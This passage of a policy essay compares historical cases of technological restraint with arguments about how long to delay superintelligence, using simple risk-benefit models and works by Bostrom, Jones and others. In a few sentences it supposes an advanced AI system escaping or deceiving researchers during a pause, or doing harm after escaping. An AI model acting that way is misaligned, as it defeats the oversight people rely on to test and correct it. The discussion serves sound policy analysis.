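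Grace also asks whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and the precautions halved the risk. That would solve half the problem if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if one escape could destroy civilisation. Grace doubts that the scientists would have closed a large part of their field on suspicion alone, since many of them wanted to continue and to avoid government regulation. Cook-Deegan makes a similar point by comparison with motor racing, where it is easier "to hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" than to limit every engine permanently. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that competing scientists can pause their work, but weak evidence that they can stop it permanently.

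### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

By Maas's count, states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if each accounts for one programme, 22 to 29 programmes, or roughly three-quarters, ended without a lasting arsenal. The count includes programmes that governments only considered, so it overstates how often states turned back after serious work. But some states did abandon advanced programmes, including South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

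The generals and politicians who wanted nuclear weapons usually wanted protection from a particular enemy. Their countries changed course for different reasons. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s after a long domestic argument about their cost and morality. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for defence. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and allows international inspectors to check civilian nuclear facilities, has helped most of these decisions last for decades.

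Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The nuclear record is therefore a success only if the aim was to limit the number of nuclear states rather than to prevent the weapons from existing.

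### Biological weapons after 1972

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development and possession but had no system of inspections. It took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

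The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that pretended to make medicines. According to *Nuclear blindness*, Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, and the defence ministry's own facilities employed perhaps 15,000 more people. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, and the agents included plague, anthrax and smallpox. Biopreparat also used genetic engineering to improve the weapons. The programme continued for about two decades after the convention opened for signature, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992.

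The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program is the clearest warning in the record against relying on promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union could hide the work because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. AI has a similar problem, since the same chips can train many kinds of model. But the United States does not seem to have suffered much for its restraint. The Soviet Union gained a huge stock of weapons that were slow and hard to control, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state that gives up a technology may be safe even if its rival cheats, as long as the technology does not give the rival a decisive advantage.

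### Human reproductive cloning

When Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments moved to prevent human cloning. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, and there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human. A company called Clonaid claimed one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. This restraint has lasted almost thirty years, mainly for moral reasons, without a binding worldwide treaty.

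It is less clear that many people were restraining themselves. Cook-Deegan found it difficult to think of a compelling reason to clone anyone and suggested that a moratorium might mainly serve to thwart "an egocentric billionaire". Early cloning was also dangerous, since most attempts with animals failed. Grace, by contrast, treats cloning and genetic changes to humans as technologies that would make countries more competitive but that hardly any country pursues. She mentions one person who broke the norm by editing the genes of babies in China and went to prison for it.

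Cook-Deegan also explains why the method used for recombinant DNA might fail for cloning. For most of the previous 23 years, the United States had refused federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation. The work moved to private clinics, where the government could not control or even monitor it. A ban on funding works when one funder dominates, as the NIH did in molecular biology, but is nearly useless against researchers who have their own money.

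A different weakness of strict laws is that legislators cannot foresee every use of a technology. In 1995 researchers proposed a way for women with certain inherited diseases to have healthy children, by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. The child would inherit a few genes from the donor. Cook-Deegan thought this was probably a crime under German law, although the lawmakers had been worried about something else. He thought a committee that could judge each case would be better than a precise list of forbidden techniques.

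### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of opposite forms. Such a cell would hardly react with most ordinary biological molecules, which is partly why the idea attracted researchers, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) lists more stable medicines and long-term information storage among the hoped-for uses. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team that planned to build mirror cells.

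In December 2024 several members of that team joined dozens of other scientists in arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. The group published a paper in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes them as saying they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

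Not everyone accepted the warning about mirror bacteria. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that the immunologist Dr Perrin thought it included too little about the immune system's ability to respond and about the drugs that might work against the bacteria. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical essay, compares the warning to earlier alarms about biotechnology disasters that never happened.

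So far, nobody has imposed a binding international ban on mirror life. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI, the British research funder, only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

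Meanwhile the technology has kept advancing. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) acknowledges that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make them was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reported in April that no self-replicating mirror organism existed. In late May Rigouts and Becker described the idea as moving from theory towards practical feasibility.

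A researcher at the J. Craig Venter Institute tells The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes* that scientists develop many of the tools needed for mirror life for other reasons, but that these tools still bring it closer. Mirror proteins, for instance, may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These other uses make it hard to decide where to stop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants funders to require a risk assessment with every proposal and international bodies to write down the norm against creating mirror life. There is no sign that anyone has defied the scientists' appeal, but it hasn't been tested, because no mirror cell has yet been ready to build.

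### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues respond to cases like these by arguing that a technology is easy to restrict if something else does the job almost as well for a similar price. A country can do without nuclear power, for example, because it can burn coal or gas. In their view, the true test of restraint is a technology with no substitute, and efforts to prevent its development will fail if it also offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

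Nuclear weapons are their main example, because these are so much more powerful than any alternative. They give three others. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies used licences and censorship to control the printing press but did not halt the growth of Protestantism. Early in the nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read messages. Encryption software spread over the internet anyway, and the policy collapsed within five years.

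The last three examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Barnett and colleagues draw. Printing, machinery and encryption already existed when a few governments tried to stop them from spreading or to control their use. Those governments' failure is good evidence that one country cannot keep a useful design to itself for long. But nobody had tried to persuade every country that could develop these technologies not to do so.

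The table applies the test to the five cases and sorts them by the main causes of restraint.

| Case | Main causes of restraint | Good substitute? | Quick, large advantage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fear of harming others; threat of regulation | No | Large for science, slower for industry | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Nuclear weapons | Cost, treaty, foreign and public pressure | For some, a powerful ally | Yes | Nine countries have them; most programmes ended |
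| Biological weapons | Treaty, moral concern, doubts about military value | Yes, for nuclear powers | Doubtful | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | Moral concern, doubts about safety | Partly, other fertility treatments | No | No confirmed birth |
| Mirror life | Fear of catastrophe, technical difficulty | Partly, mirror molecules made without cells | No | Nobody has built it |

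Cloning and mirror life fit the test well, and so does recombinant DNA, since Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation are possible. Biological weapons fit badly, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on them despite a ban and despite already having thousands of nuclear weapons. Having a substitute therefore does not guarantee restraint. Nuclear weapons fit only in part. As the test implies, no group of states prevented their invention, but most governments that considered acquiring them went without, even though they were the most powerful weapons in the world. This counts against the view that an overwhelming advantage leaves a country no choice.

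In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues quietly narrow their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later say this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim cannot be disproved, because whenever people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was not decisive. The objection is strong, and it also applies to the table, because anyone who fills in the columns today already knows the results. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be, and then naming a technology that nobody will succeed in stopping. They have in effect named one, AI that replaces workers, but have not set a date.

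Drago compares AI with renewable energy to make his most useful argument, that people can create substitutes on purpose. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil. Governments and investors funded renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, and its cost eventually fell far enough to compete. Nuclear weapons provide another example, which Drago does not use. When the United States promised to defend South Korea, it gave the country part of the security a bomb would have provided. Policy therefore partly determines whether a technology has a substitute, and a government that wanted to restrain one kind of AI could begin by funding an alternative kind.

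This would be harder than it was for energy, because a wind turbine produces the same electricity as a coal plant, while a tool that helps a worker may never match a system that does the whole job for less. Drago also acknowledges that time is short. The market for tools that assist people is strongest while those people still have wages to spend, and it could shrink if many of them lost their jobs first.

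### What the record leaves out

Any count of past restraint is unreliable because successful restraint leaves little evidence. When an official rejects a proposed weapon, the only record may be a memo, if that, whereas a weapon that gets built ends up in museums and history books. Maas also thinks historians misread some of the cases they do find, assuming that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked when the real reason was risk or a treaty. For both reasons, he believes people underestimate how common restraint is.

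The opposite error is to count a lack of interest as restraint. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its three cases. Faster vaccine trials would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. Most of the benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, go to the public rather than the company that builds the plant. If no one could have captured the value, there was little temptation to resist. The same doubt applies to cloning.

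Suppose that over a century people wanted 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and refused 40. If historians know of 54 that were built but only 10 that were refused, the rate of refusal will appear to be 16% instead of 40%. If they also mistakenly count 20 technologies that nobody wanted as refusals, the apparent rate rises to 36%, which is close to the true rate only because the two errors happen to offset each other. Nobody knows how large either error is in reality.

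The way researchers compile the lists makes this worse. AI Impacts looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, which is a reasonable way to find examples but not to estimate how common they are. Barnett and colleagues chose their failures in a similar way. The record can refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but researchers can't use it to estimate how likely people are to give up the next one.

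### Conditions that helped, and how AI compares

The record is more useful for showing what the successful cases had in common. Maas names three features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: the technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable along the way; one institution controlled the work; and the public disliked the idea. He thinks all three are absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons.

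The lack of profitable intermediate steps may be the most important factor. A half-built nuclear-powered aircraft is worth nothing, so a government that loses patience can cancel it and save money. Intermediate AI models, by contrast, make money. Mirror life lies between the two. Some steps towards it are useful in medicine, but the last step, a living mirror cell, is distinct enough for scientists to describe and oppose. Nobody can identify the last step in AI development with the same confidence.

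AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, whose funding gave it power over nearly every American laboratory that worked on recombinant DNA. Several companies with different investors are developing frontier models. A government might gain similar power by controlling the supply of advanced chips.

Public dislike is easier to change. Maas was writing in August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so his judgement on this point may be out of date. AI Impacts found that accidents can influence opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. But public reactions are hard to predict or direct. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that countries should abolish nuclear power, when they might have concluded only that reactors needed better designs.

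In medicine and nuclear power, the people who decide whether something is safe usually don't profit from it. AI Impacts observes that regulators get blamed for approving harmful products but seldom for blocking good ones. This makes them too cautious for many purposes, and probably led to deaths during the pandemic, but it also explains how they can resist enormous commercial pressure. An AI company that judges the safety of its own model has an incentive to approve it.

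Regulators also need to be able to detect the activity they regulate. A nuclear power station is obvious long before it opens, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Recombinant DNA research was hard to detect too, but the field was small and its members knew one another. AI research involves far more people, many of whom have already built careers on making models more capable.

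Even if AI had all these advantages, restraint might have to meet a higher standard. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them prevents about half the harm. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, matching the record on nuclear weapons, where about three-quarters of programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, would not be enough. Restraint would have to include every developer capable of building such a system, or last until someone found a way to make it safe.

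## What extra time is worth and what it costs

Even if everyone agreed to wait until advanced AI was safe, they could wait too long. In the meantime people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and the world would remain exposed to other dangers that AI might have reduced. A simple model gives a rough idea of when another year of waiting is worth these losses.

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, if developers build it now. Let r be how far that chance falls if they wait a year, and c the share of AI's benefits that the year costs. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, building now is worth 1 − p. Waiting is worth (1 − p + r)(1 − c), because success becomes more likely but there is slightly less to gain from it. The product of r and c is tiny, so waiting is better, near enough, if

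r > c(1 − p).

Suppose only the people now alive matter. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would have saved all of them, c is 0.75%. With p at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%. Carlsmith, who uses the same death rate, thinks a reduction of this size would be quite easy to achieve each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

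The gains from waiting probably shrink over time. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points, well above the threshold. Each later year lowers it by less, and after about ten years, when the risk has fallen to roughly 7%, further waiting is no longer worthwhile. At the same rate of progress, a risk that started at 5% would not justify any delay.

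### What changes the threshold

If AI would save only one in ten of the people who die each year, c falls to 0.075% and the threshold to 0.06 points. New treatments also need trials and factories, but that wait lowers c only if doctors could get the same cures another way, for instance with weaker AI. Otherwise, if cures would arrive ten years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the cures by a year.

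The threshold is higher if safe AI would prevent other catastrophes. If h is the yearly chance of a disaster that safe AI would have prevented, a delay is worthwhile if r > (c + h)(1 − p). Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Using his figure for h raises the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.68 percentage points. But he also thinks that AI short of superintelligence could make it easier to engineer a pandemic. If h rose to 1%, the threshold would be 1.4 points. However, h should include only the danger that superintelligence would remove, and the first years after superintelligence might be dangerous too.

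The result also depends on somebody using the time well. If a pause stops safety research too, r is close to zero and the delay is a loss. r could even be negative if unused chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause and allowed a sudden jump afterwards. Carlsmith therefore sees research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI, as the main purpose of restraint. Some people are more pessimistic about such research, or fear that it would make AI more capable, and would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence. That would probably take decades, so the delay would have to reduce risk by much more to be justified.

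### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case for short delays. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would let them live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

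Much lower risks can justify waiting if people can also choose to build it later. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here k is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate afterwards. If the result is negative, developers should launch at once. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

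That is far shorter than the ten years in the simple model, mainly because Bostrom uses a different death rate. To give the average person 40 more years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. In reality, people die mostly in old age, so only about 0.75% die each year. The table compares the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives using the actual death rate.

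| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But 0.75% is much closer to the actual death rate for the next few years, so Bostrom's method supports longer delays than his own figures do.

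His results also change with other assumptions. In the case with a delay of eight months, caring 3% less about each successive year raises the delay to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay disappears. The delay is about a year if people also value each extra year of life less as their lives get longer.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use its help. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system must be safe enough to study, because a pause would come too late if the system could escape or deceive the researchers during it.

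### People who do not exist yet

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Jan Kulveit objected in the paper's LessWrong discussion that Bostrom also leaves out much of what living people want, which may include their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He also doubted that voters and governments give much weight to people who might live in the distant future. He may be right, but that is a weak reason to leave future people out when asking what governments should do.

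In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that humanity could eventually settle other galaxies and support an enormous number of lives, so every second of delay wastes a huge number of possible ones. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

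In the simple model, c is then almost zero, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance of another catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers against each other. According to Bostrom, Binder finds that waiting should end when the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting about 28 years, until the risk was around 1%. Even someone who cares mostly about future generations should therefore not wait for certainty. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

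Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can make humanity safer. One reason is that it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year, the total risk is about 9.5% over 20 years but 4.9% over ten. The other reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the risk rises until society has shifted enough research towards reducing it, and then falls.

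Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument works best for dangers that continue for as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear war. If most of the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on a superintelligence, taking that step earlier does not shorten it and may leave less time to prepare. They also consider faster progress in every field, including safety, so their main result does not count against slowing AI while safety research continues.

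### Longer lives and greater wealth

Besides material abundance, Barnett and colleagues hope that automation will bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain and control over our own emotional states. They don't quantify these benefits, but the benefits are a serious argument against delay, because people who live through a delay would miss out on them for a time, as well as those who die during it.

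Suppose AI extended nobody's life but made each remaining year q times as good, and that people had 40 years left. Waiting would give them one ordinary year, followed by a slightly better chance of 39 good ones. It would pay if

r > [(1 − p)q − 1] / 39q.

With p at 20%, the threshold is about 0.8 points if life becomes twice as good and 1.8 points if it becomes ten times as good. So abundance could be a stronger reason to hurry than the death rate, if it improved life that much.

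Greater wealth alone may not justify a large risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. It then varies γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and on these figures even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than the average American's is now. In that case, people should not accept a 20% risk of extinction for the sake of wealth alone.

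In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a risk of extinction each year it runs. If γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1%, people should use AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should not use AI at all. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. His second model has a single risk at the start, and the table gives the highest risk worth taking.

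| What AI provides | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because, as Jones puts it, deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". In his model, extra years of life also lose value more slowly than extra consumption. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on abundance, and it is weaker if researchers could find the same cures without superintelligence. Several readers on LessWrong raised this point against Bostrom, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

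Jones's model also implies that people who care a great deal about the future should accept almost no risk if AI only makes them richer, as one might expect from *Astronomical Waste*. Strangely, if AI also halves the death rate, they should accept a risk of more than 90%. This is because people in the model must choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it, so refusing means that all later generations die at the old rate. If they could adopt it later, a much smaller risk might be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

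Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended his model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had caused it to miss the best overall choice, and that in the corrected version a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones's highest acceptable risks are the most people should accept if they have no better option, so they do not show that people should accept such risks today.

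### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can also be worthwhile because people learn things that change their decision, a benefit economists call option value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new AI system is safe and a 20% chance that it is fatal, and that a year of tests would show which. A safe system is worth 1 and life without it is worth w. Building at once is worth 0.8. With c still at 0.75%, waiting is worth 0.794 + 0.2w, because people who learn that the system is fatal can leave it switched off. If w is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.894.

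Waiting has this advantage only if the tests reveal something and a mistake can't be undone. If the tests reveal nothing, people will have lost a year and still face the same gamble, which is then worth 0.794. If they could undo a mistake, they could build the system now and find out by using it, which would be worth 0.8 + 0.2w, slightly more than waiting. Option value is therefore greatest when a mistake is irreversible and knowledge is growing quickly.

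The value of the tests also depends on w. If w were 40/1,400, as in Bostrom's choice between now and never, the tests would hardly be worth a year. But if developers could repair a dangerous system within a few years, w would be close to 1 and the tests would be extremely valuable.

Real tests would reveal less than this. In Bostrom's version, a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time, and developers run another test whenever they have reduced the risk by a fifth. The best plan is then to let the results determine the launch date. Developers launch early after repeated passes and do more work after failures. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

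Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that already exists. In their model, the technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Their example starts with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

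They assume that half of the industries using the technology could not give it up after a disaster, and that the damage in each industry would be one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, it would be best to take about 40 years to adopt AI everywhere if it raised economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raised growth to 3.8%. A faster-growing technology calls for more caution because the damage it can do grows along with its abilities. The future is also so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But if the potential damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

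Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, which would favour trying it in a few industries first. The assumption is harder to defend for superintelligence, because we would learn little about whether it was safe to build from 20 years without it. We would have to learn that from research, so their result supportsslow adoption of today's AI more than it supports simply waiting to build superintelligence.

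The economist Joshua Gans also studies technologies whose harms become clear only over time. He finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is a good argument against delaying ordinary AI products, because a company can compensate people harmed by a mistaken diagnosis or a faulty robot. But liability can't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, and a company may take too many risks if the damage could exceed everything it owns.

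A government can also gain some option value without delaying anything, by making it possible to slow AI development later if stronger evidence of danger appears. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open. Such preparation costs money, but it does not delay any cures until somebody uses it.

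### The fear of permanent stagnation

A pause keeps options open only if it can end. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but never finds the right moment. Even more consistent leaders might keep postponing the launch if most of them were always healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades. The danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

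Suppose a five-year pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12% but loses 3.7% of the benefits. If safe AI without delay is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, pausing is worth about 0.85 and building now 0.8, as long as there is no danger that the pause becomes permanent. If life without advanced AI is worth only 0.03, a 6% chance of permanence cancels the gain. If it is worth 0.5, a 14% chance does. People who fear both stagnation and AI can therefore reasonably oppose a pause when the risk from AI is moderate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the pause is worth having unless the chance of permanence is above about 28%, even if life without advanced AI is worth only 0.03.

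The decline in construction of nuclear power plants after about 1970 makes the fear of a permanent ban plausible, although countries had other sources of electricity. If superintelligence promised long life and enormous wealth, many people would want to end a ban. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless one country or international body controlled the decision. A later generation could also reverse a ban, but that would be too late for people who had died in the meantime.

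The rules for a pause can reduce the danger. Carlsmith prefers a series of decisions, each with safety standards that developers can realistically meet, over one long pause that ends when someone declares the problem solved. He criticises some advocates of restraint for demanding formal proof or near-total consensus before work resumes, because waiting another year also does harm. An expiry date would help prevent stagnation, but it could also force governments to restart development before it was safe.

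Fear of permanent stagnation is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers can only delay technology, so on their view we would lose some years of benefits to a pause, but not all of them. People who fear a permanent ban must accept that humanity can give up advanced AI, which the strong inevitability claim denies.

### AI as a normal technology

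Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that society faces a single decision about when to launch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. After a better model is invented, companies still have to turn it into useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work. Factories, for example, gained relatively little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them.

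On this view, governments will usually have time to notice harms and respond with ordinary policies, such as safety rules for particular industries. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, with better defences against misuse and more ways to recover from accidents. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

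If they are right, both sides have less reason to worry about timing. The risk p may be small, which weakens the case for a pause. But if hospitals and companies will need decades to make use of the AI they already have, stopping work on the next model for a year would delay few benefits, so c is small too. Even without regulation, the economy might adopt AI gradually, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Their model still supports regulation, because companies ignore some of the harm they do to others and may adopt AI first where it is most dangerous.

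Slow adoption is less of a safeguard against a system that does harm before anyone buys it. A developer could use a new model to build its successor before hospitals had reorganised to use it, and a model that escaped could do harm without being sold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence alone does not give a system power, and that people can use monitoring and other familiar security measures to limit what it does. This is a disagreement about p, and evidence about how slowly factories adopted electricity cannot settle it.

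### Who gains and loses from waiting

A single value of c also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. If p is 20% and that person cares only about living longer, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers p by at least 0.06 percentage points. For a patient with a 5% chance of dying that year, the delay has to lower p by about 4 points. The two could therefore want very different launch dates even if they agreed completely about the dangers of AI.

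People who are poor or unhappy also have more to gain from a change and less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Jones similarly expects people on low incomes to accept greater risks, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But giving priority to the worst off could also favour delay. Someone who thinks it is bad to die before about 70, but that living far longer adds little, would want to protect the young, who could lose decades of ordinary life if AI went wrong. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

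People's actual preferences may not follow from their age or health. Grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that many people, religious or not, find the prospect of biological immortality repellent. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people. But in *Full speed ahead*, his response to the paper, he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

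## Who is entitled to set the pace

The healthy and the dying may disagree over when superintelligence should arrive. No calculation can settle that disagreement, because it is about whose interests should count for more. In practice, frontier developers settle it when they choose how fast to train and release new models.

Critics of this arrangement argue that developing transformative AI would impose large and perhaps irreversible risks on everyone, and that people exposed to such risks should have a say in whether to run them. Because a few companies now make that decision, these critics want development to require some form of public authorisation. According to Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants people to make choices about AI collectively and democratically instead of "letting market forces play out".

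### Risk without permission

The claim about risk holds even if extinction is very unlikely. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected death toll of 8 million, and no government would knowingly let a chemical company take that risk on its own authority. Someone who sees no chance of extinction can still accept most of the premise, since transformative AI would affect nearly everyone's work. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

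It is harder to call the harms of AI "irreversible" if they don't include extinction or a permanent loss of control. Governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, and they can repeal a bad law. If unemployment were the only danger, the argument would support ordinary taxes and labour laws, but hardly a duty to get the public's permission before training a model.

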